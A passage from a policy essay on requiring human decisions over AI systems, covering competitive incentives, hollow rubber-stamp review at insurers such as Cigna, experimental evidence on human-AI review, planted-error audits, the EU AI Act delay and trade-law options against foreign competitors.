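These figures show why a company might be reluctant to repeat Anthropic's delay, because it would bear the commercial cost of releasing a model late while the world gained a few days. They don't show that the delay failed, since its main purpose was to make one model safer.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that voluntary action can still spread. When new recruits had chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and writes that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Because restraint attracts staff, it carries a smaller competitive penalty. This probably works better for practices that put little burden on a company than for a long delay.

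Detection isn't enough to enforce the rule without a penalty. Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) replied that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. Without penalties, the expected fine would be zero even if evaluators raised the chance of detection to nearly 100%. They could still publish what they find, which might embarrass a company that depends on a reputation for safety.

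To enforce a law, regulators would also need something to measure. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and shift computing power away from capabilities research. They estimate that capping this research at 15% from January 2027 would delay very rapid AI progress by about a year. An auditor can measure computing power far more easily than a doctor's attention, though companies would have reason to label capabilities research as something else.

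These proposals would require delay and outside checks more than human decisions. Amodei's principles for legislation cover risk assessments, testing, evaluators, waiting periods and government power to block dangerous models. None would require a person to make particular research decisions, although the waiting period is meant to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement. The British prime minister's call for a global pact, endorsed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, comes closer in principle because the pact would require humans always to control AI. The 2026 calls are therefore good evidence that competitors may ask for a common restraint, but much weaker evidence that they want people to keep making decisions.

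### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote the argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but small firms can't. For example, if risk assessments and testing cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them, while one with $20 million would spend 25%.

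Delay could help the leading company too. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In an earlier case, steam-powered mills gained from factory laws.

But parts of the plan would be odd choices for a company that only wanted protection. The waiting period would apply first to whichever company had the most capable new model, so rivals could catch up while it waited. Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with the new rules, according to a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company seeking protection would more likely ask that compliance shield it from lawsuits.

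Much depends on whom the law covers. Amodei's proposals target frontier companies, but Sacks objected that they wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Defining "frontier" narrowly would answer most of that objection, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

A mandate for human decisions is less open to this charge. If a doctor must spend ten minutes on each refused claim, the cost per refusal is about the same for an insurer with a hundred refusals as for one with a million. The charge becomes more plausible when the rule also requires audits, certified software or a compliance department.

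### How compliance unravels

With many competitors, a few violations can make a rule collapse even when almost everyone else is keeping it. In the example with eleven firms and c = 4, a firm that complies gets 2 if all the others comply too, but once four rivals delegate, it gets 0, the same as it would with no rule.

A firm gains 3 by breaking the rule however many others do, but its expected fine falls as more firms break it. Suppose the regulator can prove one case a year and the fine is 10. A lone violator is certain to be fined, so it loses by breaking the rule. With four violators, each has a one-in-four chance of being fined, and the expected fine is only 2.5. If three firms break the rule because they underestimate the regulator, a fourth therefore gains by joining them, a fifth gains more, and eventually all eleven delegate. Two violators are enough to start this when c is 5.5, and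 one is enough when c is 7. Better AI can therefore reduce the number of violators needed to start the spread, even while every firm is still obeying the rule.

Dasdan argues that even in Europe, with its wealth and strong institutions, collective limits on competition over productivity hold only partly, have a high cost, and weaken over time. The European example doesn't support so broad a claim, because a regulator with enough inspectors can keep the risk of being caught high no matter how many firms break the rule.

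A regulator with few inspectors can also choose its targets better. Mark Kleiman, a public policy scholar, recommended concentrating enforcement on a few offenders at a time to reduce crime. The regulator could announce the order in which it would investigate the eleven firms. The first firm would comply because it would be sure to be fined 10 if it didn't. The second would then be next in line and comply for the same reason, as would each firm after it. This could restore compliance even if all eleven firms were breaking the rule at the start, without more staff or a higher fine. But before moving on from each firm, the regulator would need more than signatures to show that people there were making the decisions again.

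## Compliance in which the human only signs

When a rule requires a doctor to make the decision, an insurer can comply by paying a doctor to sign whatever the software proposes. This is hollow compliance, since the doctor doesn't affect the decision. It differs from defection, where the insurer sends out refusals that no doctor has signed, and from honest error, where a doctor considers the case and gets it wrong.

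Nick van Terheyden's dispute with Cigna over a blood test seems to include both hollow compliance and honest error. The first refusal was one of those that Cigna's doctors signed without reading. When he appealed, according to ProPublica, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. This doctor considered his records but reasoned poorly, since van Terheyden could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test.

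One way to tell a reviewer who only signs from one who makes an honest mistake would be to give the reviewer the same file twice, some weeks apart, with opposite recommendations from the AI. A reviewer who signs both isn't deciding anything, while one who makes an honest mistake will probably make it both times. The test works best on cases with a clear answer, since AI advice can reasonably sway a careful reviewer in a close case.

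SmarterArticles quotes two researchers who named parts of this problem in 2019. Ben Wagner used "quasi-automation" for systems that include people as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism", and warned that laws on fully automated decisions don't apply once someone is there to stamp the result. Madeleine Clare Elish used "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who protects an automated system by taking the blame when it fails, as the front of a car protects the driver by absorbing a crash.

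### How a review becomes empty

Doctors at the insurer Cigna refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, or $20,000 if a doctor costs the insurer $200 an hour. Spending ten minutes on each claim would have taken about 50,000 hours and cost $10 million. If regulators accept either kind of review, competition favours the cheaper one.

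When refusing a claim costs less, the insurer can afford to contest smaller claims, so it refuses more of them. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared, and one former doctor said clearing fifty took ten seconds. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal manually would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors.

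With so many cases, reviewers agree by default, because agreeing takes one click while disagreeing means opening the file and finding a reason. Agreeing is also usually safe if the software is usually right. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily automation bias. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes an experiment in which people had about a minute for each résumé. Without AI advice, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often, but when the AI favoured one group, they followed it up to 90% of the time.

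Reviewers who seldom work through a case themselves also lose the skill to do it. In a model from *The Institutional Window* (2026), people gain φ in skill when they work on a case the AI gets wrong and lose γ whenever they leave a case to the AI. When the AI fails at rate π, they must work on a share γ/(φπ + γ) of cases to keep their skill constant. If φ is ten times γ, that share is 50% when the AI fails 10% of the time and 91% when it fails 1% of the time. The learning rates are assumptions, but people still need to work on a larger share of cases as the AI improves, as long as they learn less from checking a correct answer than from finding a wrong one.

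By this point the reviewer has neither the time nor the skill to disagree, but still signs. A doctor's name on the letter van Terheyden received made the result of a software match look like a medical opinion and gave him someone to blame for it.

Cigna told PropPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It has also said the process "is not powered by AI or an algorithm", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Patients sued, and Courthouse News reports that a federal judge let part of the case proceed because Cigna's terms required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. The case was still open in August 2026, when both sides asked for later deadlines in a *Joint Stipulation*.

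### The cost to firms that review sincerely

Hollow compliance brings back the competitive penalty that the rule was supposed to remove. In the two-firm game, keeping people costs each firm 4. If one firm instead pays someone 0.5 just to sign while its rival reviews sincerely, it wins 5 from the rival and ends up with 4.5, compared with 2 if it had also reviewed sincerely. The sincere firm gets −3, the same as if its rival employed nobody.

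If both firms hire signers, each gets −0.5, slightly less than the 0 they would get with no rule. Neither firm's owners get the 6 that human involvement is worth to them, because their staff don't decide anything. A fine for missing signatures wouldn't change this, because both firms already provide the signatures.

### What experiments show about reviewers

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies requiring human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed software seem acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. Most of the research available to him was about simpler tools such as risk scores.

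Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to update their 2024 meta-analysis. The original combined 370 results, mostly from older kinds of AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. The update covers generative AI and includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. It found a similar gain of 0.53 over people alone and a somewhat larger shortfall of 0.35. Only 171 of the results bear on the shortfall, because few experiments test the AI on its own. In the experiments that did, leaving the task to the better of the two would have produced better results on average than combining them.

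*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared shared decisions with full delegation. Members of the public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned more for being right. Some saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The August 2026 version also estimates the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access.

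| Who decides | Correct with GPT-4o | Estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | not applicable |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| AI when it is confident, people otherwise | 74.9% | 86.7% |

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided, but this did little damage. Their larger mistake was overruling a confident AI that was usually right, because they trusted their own judgement too much. With GPT-5.6 Sol, requiring a person to decide every case would cause 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than full delegation. That estimate assumes people respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. Experts might also do better than the public.

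Professionals can also fail to notice that an AI has become unreliable. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a November trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with AI help while researchers lowered the AI's accuracy in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. By the end the AI was always wrong, so they must have overruled it in most of the final cases, but only six volunteered that it had got worse. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports another trial, on reviews of court rulings against people who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. When the AI's advice was wrong, reviewers who saw it tended to do slightly worse than those who didn't.

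An earlier field experiment suggests that better AI can make people less careful. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés and varied the quality of the AI advice. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters were right 75.4% of the time with an AI that was 75% accurate, and 74.4% with one that was 85% accurate. Without human review, the better AI would have been right about ten percentage points more often than either group.

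### Paying someone to look for rare errors

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that reviewers become more expensive to motivate as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm might respond by delaying better AI, choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or relying on AI alone and accepting some failures. A rule requiring human decisions forbids the last option, but a firm can get nearly the same result by paying people to sign without reviewing the AI's work.

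*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of the argument. Suppose a reviewer would check a case properly for $5, and a proper check always finds any error. The employer can't see the reviewer's effort, so it pays a bonus whenever the final result is right. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be $50 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the bonus has to be $500, and at 0.1%, $5,000. The employer also pays it in almost every case, because the AI is almost always right.

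Yin and colleagues show that the cost grows without limit under any payment based only on whether results are right. Random checks of ordinary cases don't solve the problem, because most of those cases contain no error to miss. Their proof assumes that payments can't be negative. Threatening reviewers with dismissal could help, but how much they have to lose limits the effect. The model leaves out professional conscience, which makes some doctors read files that nobody pays them to read.

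At an error rate of 0.1%, a company would spend $5,000 on effort for each error found, even if it could observe that effort and pay for it directly. That may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis, but it clearly isn't for a $350 blood test if accuracy is the only concern.

### Remedies

**Planted errors.** Yin and colleagues propose giving reviewers some cases in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong. If 2% of cases are planted and catching one earns $250, checking earns the reviewer an average of $5 per case, however accurate the AI is. The employer can alter the AI's output or reuse old cases in which someone corrected a real mistake. In insurance, old cases are safer because no patient is waiting for the result. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans.

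Planting test cases is the most promising remedy under a collective mandate, because a regulator could send the same cases to every insurer and compare how many each one caught. It works only if insurers and their reviewers can't recognise the planted cases. Otherwise, an insurer might send those to its best doctors and have the rest signed in batches.

Bonuses can also have side effects. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that targeted bonuses improved the joint performance of people and AI, but participants completed fewer tasks and sometimes relied less on the AI even when it was clearly better.

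**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer.** The heart-sound trial doesn't support making people decide first as a way to stop them from anchoring on the AI's recommendation. Physicians who had to form their own view first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. When the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. The groups were small and the task was narrow, so this doesn't show that the method is harmful. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that an ideal combination of people's judgements and the AI's probabilities would be right 75.3% of the time, barely better than letting the AI decide when it was confident and leaving the rest to people.

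**Caseload limits.** Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, distinguishes reviewers who have too much to check from those who stop paying attention because nothing ever goes wrong. A cap on cases should help reviewers who are overloaded, but it does little for those who have stopped paying attention, who may need regular practice at doing the work without AI. Hallsworth cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which those who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue, but the survey doesn't test whether a cap improves decisions.

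**Written reasons.** *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of agreements and requiring a documented reason for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing, so that agreement is no longer the easier choice. But reviewers could have AI write their reasons, and reasons supplied by the AI may make people agree more. Pan (2026), in *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem*, cites a Harvard study of 228 evaluators in which AI recommendations raised agreement by 19 percentage points and written rationales raised it by another five. Pan concludes that explanations made oversight worse, but the figures measure agreement, not accuracy. In the update by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI explanations were associated with larger improvements in performance.

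CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that people vary widely in how well they match faces, and that face-recognition software performs about as well as the better human matchers. An average reviewer may therefore add little to the software's results. Testing candidates before hiring them as reviewers would help, but fewer people would qualify.

Colorado's presumption puts the burden of proof on employers who see a score. This helps rejected applicants, who can't see how the employer decided. Nobody knows yet how well it works, because the law applies only from January 2027. Employers will probably collect whatever evidence the rules count in their favour, including records of past disagreements with the software.

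### Why an override rate can mislead

Regulators could require companies to publish how often their reviewers overrule the AI. A rate of zero over many thousands of cases would be a good reason to investigate, but other rates are much harder to interpret.

| Reviewer | Cases overruled | AI errors corrected | New errors | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
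| Reads carefully | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Overrules 2% at random | 20 | about 0.4 | about 19.6 | about 39 |
| Reads, but is overconfident | 100 | 15 | 85 | 90 |

The careful reviewer halves the number of errors and the random one nearly doubles it, though both have the same override rate. The overconfident reviewer has the highest rate and the worst results. A company under pressure to show a rate of 2% could tell its staff to overrule one case in fifty.

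Frequent overrides don't guarantee good judgement. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, cites a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, so they were not just signing. But in a separate study of 62 judges, only some made better decisions than the algorithm.

A regulator would learn more from planted cases than from an override rate. It could measure the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct and the share of right outputs that they overturn, though the second would require planting some cases with correct AI answers.

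### When a sincere reviewer makes decisions worse

The careful reviewer in the table corrects 75% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns about 0.5% of its correct answers. If a better AI makes only 2 errors in 1,000 cases, the same reviewer, working at the same rates, corrects 1.5 of them on average and adds about 5, so the number of errors rises from 2 to about 5.5. In general, a reviewer reduces errors only if pq is greater than (1 − p)f, where p is the AI's error rate, q is the share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its correct answers the reviewer overturns. As p falls, the reviewer has to make fewer mistakes to reduce errors at all.

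A randomised trial at Yale, in which Ali Merali gave tasks to more than 500 professionals, suggests that human review can already make professional work worse. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) reports that stronger models produced better work, but that the advantage disappeared after human review because reviewers often edited the best work back towards the average. In that trial, signing the work without reviewing it would have given better results than sincere review.

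Reviewers are most useful when they know something the AI doesn't, like a manager who has heard about a delivery driver's broken van. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result in theory. If a person and an AI have largely the same information, the best arrangement switches directly from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone as the AI improves, with no stage in between where the person should decide with AI advice.

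A reviewer can still be useful in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. An AI may repeat one mistake across thousands of cases, and a single alert person could stop all of them. Measured accuracy also depends on who defines a correct decision, and an insurer may define it differently from its patients. A law can limit the harm from bad reviews by requiring review only for decisions against the patient, as Illinois and California do. If a doctor can overturn the AI's refusals but can't add new ones, the doctor's mistakes cost the insurer money but don't leave patients with unpaid bills.

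### Better decisions or human decisions

This evidence is a serious problem for a mandate meant to improve decisions. Such a rule can fail because nobody reads the files, or because people read them and overrule an AI that was right. It would make more sense to require human decisions only where people still do better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people do better than GPT-4o in 45.5% of cases, but better than GPT-5.6 Sol in only 13.9%, and then by a small margin. A regulator would also have to check that the AI's stated confidence is accurate, since a company could reduce its reviews by inflating it.

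People subject to a decision may want something besides accuracy. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the central question is whether they can understand, question and reshape the decision. A patient might be better able to do this by talking with a doctor after a refusal than by having a doctor silently review the file beforehand.

Supporters of a mandate meant to keep people deciding may accept lower accuracy. But if people only sign the AI's decisions, the mandate has failed completely, even if every decision is correct. Making people decide before they see the AI's answer therefore becomes more attractive, because it ensures that someone has formed a judgement, whether or not that judgement is better. Planted errors are less useful, because there is no correct answer to what an owner should want her firm to become.

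An owner who wants to make a decision herself doesn't need a bonus to think it through, unlike an employee who reviews claims all day for someone else. She may still be tempted to sign whatever the AI suggests if her rivals decide faster that way. But a rule that reserves a few large decisions for her requires far fewer signatures than one that has a hired reviewer sign every claim.

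## Competitors outside the jurisdiction and trade measures against them

A national law binds only the firms that national authorities can reach. Activity can move to places or actors the law doesn't cover, which economists call leakage. If it does, the competitive penalty for keeping human decision-making can return even if every firm at home obeys the law.

Suppose a third firm joins the two-firm game from abroad, where it can delegate freely. If it competes with the home firms as closely as they compete with each other, each home firm that keeps people loses 5 to it. Under a rule that binds only the two home firms, each gets −3 (6 − 4 − 5) instead of 2. With no rule, all three firms delegate and get 0. The home firms wanted the rule when they competed only with each other, but now they would be better off without it.

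Most foreign rivals aren't that close. If only one customer in five would consider the foreign firm, each home firm loses 1 to it.

| Loss to the foreign firm | Each home firm's result under the rule, c = 4 | Same, c = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | +0.5 |
| 1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −3 | −4.5 |

The rule is worth having as long as each home firm loses less than v − c to foreign rivals. That limit is 2 when c is 4, but only 0.5 when c is 5.5. Because better AI raises c, it can make the rule no longer worth having even if foreign rivals win no more customers than before.

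Firms in this position will ask lawmakers to repeal the rule, delay it or protect them from imports. Lawmakers will find it hard to tell from these requests whether an owner sincerely values human judgement, because owners who never did will ask for the same delay.

### Europe delays its AI Act

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delays as 16 and 12 months respectively.

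Companies had asked for a longer pause. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reports that 46 executives, including those of Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, called for a two-year pause. Their letter, published by the EU AI Champions Initiative, said complex regulation threatened industry's ability to deploy AI "at the scale required by global competition". The heads of two insurers, Axa and Alan, also signed. When member governments adopted the delay, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

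The regulation itself attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. Foreign competition also explains less than the letter suggests, because the AI Act covers American and Chinese companies that sell AI in Europe. Euronews (2025) reports that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposed delay and wanted bolder changes. American companies would have had less reason to want changes if the Act had burdened only their European rivals.

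The executives have a better argument about companies that use AI and compete in export markets. A carmaker that screens job applicants with AI in Stuttgart will need someone to oversee the system, while one that does so in Shenzhen won't, and both may sell cars in Brazil. But overseeing recruitment adds very little to the price of a car. This disadvantage would become serious only if the law required human involvement in many more of a company's decisions.

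Nine rights groups objected to the delay in a joint analysis summarised in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*. They complained that the EU hadn't properly assessed the delay's impact, and that reopening a law before it applies gives powerful companies a second chance to weaken it. They also feared a deregulatory race to the bottom. The game supports that concern, because each country that relaxes its rule adds another rival for firms in countries that keep theirs. *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, points out that people applying for jobs, loans or insurance will wait longer for protection.

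The delay may also distort competition within Europe. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on the market before the new date generally have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could keep selling it without the new duties, while a competitor that launches a month later would have to comply. The advantage may not last, since AI products change often.

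### American states and the federal government

American states can't charge duties on goods from other states, so they are especially exposed to losing business to states with looser rules. Early in the twentieth century, mills in states that banned child labour had to compete with mills in states that allowed it. In 1916 Congress banned interstate trade in goods made with child labour. The Supreme Court struck that law down in 1918, but in 1941 it upheld a federal law that set minimum labour standards and banned interstate trade in goods made in breach of them. After that, a state could no longer attract factories by allowing conditions below the federal minimum.

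The Trump administration has mostly tried to remove state AI rules before there is a federal one. In December 2025, the White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. Trump argued that a clutter of state rules was too risky in the race with China, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). That argument may have some force for rules on companies that develop AI, but it has little for a rule requiring a human to decide whether to dismiss a delivery driver in California, because Chinese companies gain little when a manager there has to read the driver's file.

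Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law in this way. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

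Congress hasn't settled whether to preempt state AI laws. A June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The same two members' FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules for companies that use AI, so laws on human review of dismissals or insurance claims would probably survive.

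In November Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules for developers too, and Democrats take control of the House in January. The proposal would keep federal law from overriding state mandates for human decisions, but a company could still move work to a state without one, because the bill's federal minimum doesn't require human decisions.

### Four ways to reach foreign competitors

A government can apply its rule directly to foreign suppliers. Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and organisations in the EU that use one. It also covers foreign suppliers and users if the system's output is used in the EU. This is meant to stop a European company from sending data abroad, having a high-risk system process it there and bringing back the answer. Foreign makers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the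 EU, which gives regulators someone to contact. The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so there are no results yet.

Import bans can target the way a good was made. Since 2022 the United States has presumed that anything made in China's Xinjiang region involves forced labour, unless the importer proves otherwise. Customs officers stopped thousands of shipments, worth more than $3 billion, in the first three years. But researchers at Sheffield Hallam University reported in 2023 that some solar companies had set up separate supply chains for American buyers and continued to use Xinjiang material in products for other markets. From December 2027, the EU will ban goods made with forced labour.

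The EU's deforestation law requires sellers of products such as coffee, cocoa and beef to give the coordinates of the land they came from, which inspectors can compare with satellite images. The EU postponed it in 2024 and again in 2025, the second time until the end of 2026 for larger companies. Satellite images can't show whether a person made a decision, so a government could instead copy the American approach and presume that a foreign supplier delegates its decisions unless the supplier shows otherwise.

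A border charge lets an import in but removes its price advantage. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and several other goods have owed the EU a charge for the carbon emitted in making them. The charge is based on the price that European producers pay for emissions, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. That deduction gives other governments a reason to introduce their own carbon price, and Turkey passed a law in 2025 to set up an emissions trading scheme. A similar charge on delegation would equal what a foreign firm saved by not employing people, and would fall to zero if the firm employed them.

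In the game, such a charge would keep customers from moving to the foreign firm and put both home firms back at 2, but only in the home market. If they make half their sales abroad, the foreign firm still takes 2.5 from each of them there, leaving each with −0.5. An exporter would therefore rather have no rule, even with a perfect border charge. The government could refund exporters part of the cost of keeping people, but its trading partners might challenge the refund as an illegal subsidy. The EU's carbon levy includes no such refund.

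Trade agreements can also include labour clauses. Under the US-Mexico-Canada agreement, the United States can act quickly against a single Mexican workplace that denies workers the right to organise, and can eventually penalise its exports. In the first case, in 2021, workers at a General Motors plant in Silao voted down a contract negotiated by their old union and elected an independent one a few months later. By early 2025 the United States had used the mechanism more than 30 times, including against a call centre, so it can apply to services as well as factories.

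A similar clause could let reviewers abroad complain that their employer makes them sign decisions without reading them, which they would know far more about than a customs officer would. The clause would work only if their government had agreed to let another country investigate, as Mexico did to keep its access to the American market.

### A claims office abroad

Suppose a European health insurer hires an overseas contractor to decide claims. The contractor's AI costs €1 per claim, while a ten-minute review by a European doctor paid €200 an hour would cost about €33.

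The AI Act's duty of human oversight wouldn't apply to this arrangement, although Article 2 seems to cover it because the insurer uses the AI's output in Europe. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes the pricing of health insurance but not a private insurer's decisions on claims. Article 22 of the GDPR would be more useful because it would normally forbid a fully automated refusal. The insurer would be responsible for the refusal wherever the contractor was, so regulators could fine the insurer, which has assets in Europe, without pursuing the contractor.

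Customs officers couldn't detect automated decisions, because the contractor sends back a file marked "refuse", which doesn't pass through a port and looks the same whether a doctor or software made the decision. Tax authorities could instead charge the insurer, as they already do when European businesses owe value-added tax on services bought abroad. But to remove the contractor's price advantage, the charge would have to be €32 per automated refusal, or 32 times the price of the service. That would give the contractor a strong incentive to claim that doctors made the decisions.

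A regulator could test that claim by having the insurer mix cases with planted errors into the real ones it sends abroad. This would be much easier than inspecting an office in another country.

The contractor might also actually hire doctors. At €20 an hour, ten minutes of a doctor's time would cost €3.33, a tenth of the European price. Patients would still get a human decision, but European doctors would lose the work. A law could instead require a doctor licensed in the insurer's home country, which could then discipline a careless one. However, foreign governments would suspect that the law was meant to protect local jobs.

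### What trade law permits

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid countries from treating imports worse than similar domestic products. They allow exceptions for purposes such as conserving natural resources and protecting public morals. A measure that falls under an exception still may not discriminate unjustifiably between countries or serve as disguised protectionism.

The United States tested these exceptions when it banned shrimp from countries that didn't require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO, whose Appellate Body accepted in 1998 that the ban served conservation, even though it was based on how fishermen caught the shrimp. The United States still lost, because it had required other countries to adopt essentially its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. It then agreed to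 accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and the Appellate Body approved the revised ban in 2001.

EC-Seal Products extended this reasoning to morals. The EU had banned most seal products because Europeans objected to the cruelty of seal hunts, and Canada and Norway challenged the ban. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban protected public morals but objected to how the EU applied an exception for indigenous hunters, which in practice favoured Greenland's Inuit over Canada's. The EU changed the exception and kept the ban.

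Deciding claims is a service, and services fall under a separate WTO agreement with its own exception for public morals. The United States used that exception to defend its restrictions on online gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted the moral purpose, but found that the United States hadn't shown that its ban on remote betting applied equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races.

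No WTO ruling has decided whether public morals include human decision-making. They plausibly could, because WTO panels define public morals as a community's standards of right and wrong conduct and give each country considerable freedom to set its own. The EU could cite European laws against fully automated judgements going back to 1978. But an import ban would be inconsistent and hard to defend if European insurers could automate the same decisions with a customer's consent. The complaining country could also argue that a milder measure, such as a right to human review, would be enough.

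The usual argument for a collective mandate would be a poor defence in such a case. Protecting domestic firms from rivals that delegate decisions to machines is an economic aim, and the exception covers moral aims. The government would need evidence that its citizens object to machines making the decision, as Europeans objected to the seal hunts.

Winning before a World Trade Organization panel may not settle a dispute. The organization's Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments, so the losing country can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

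### Retaliation

Powerful trading partners may respond without going to court. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for emissions from flights to and from Europe, including the part of the journey outside European airspace. China barred its airlines from taking part and held up orders for Airbus aircraft. The US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines from complying. The EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights before the first payments were due.

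Russia challenged the EU's carbon levy at the WTO in 2025, and India has called it unfair. AI rules face similar pressure. The Star reports that US Vice President JD Vance attacked the EU's "excessive" regulation in February 2025. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) notes that the EU had already weakened some environmental laws after opposition from business and the American government.

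The charge of protectionism fits a rule that accepts decisions only from local staff better than one that accepts a qualified person's decision from any country, since the second can't do much to protect local jobs. Poorer countries may still object that they can't afford the records and inspections needed to prove that a person made the decision.

### When other countries follow

Large markets can also raise standards elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car emissions, which other states and carmakers adopted. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar Brussels effect. Companies must follow EU rules to sell there, and may follow them worldwide if that costs less than making two versions of a product. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple put one in its iPhones worldwide.

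Companies keep separate versions for different jurisdictions when that is cheap. About 1.5 billion Facebook users outside Europe had contracts with the company's Irish subsidiary, which would have put them under the GDPR. In 2018, shortly before the law took effect, Facebook changed its terms to end those contracts.

Companies can also easily limit human review to the jurisdictions that require it. An international insurer can send European claims to doctors and let AI decide the rest, saving a doctor's time on every claim the AI decides. A requirement to design software for human oversight should spread more readily to other countries, since a software maker would usually prefer to maintain one product. An American hospital might therefore get software with a good override function because of European law, without having to employ anyone to use it.

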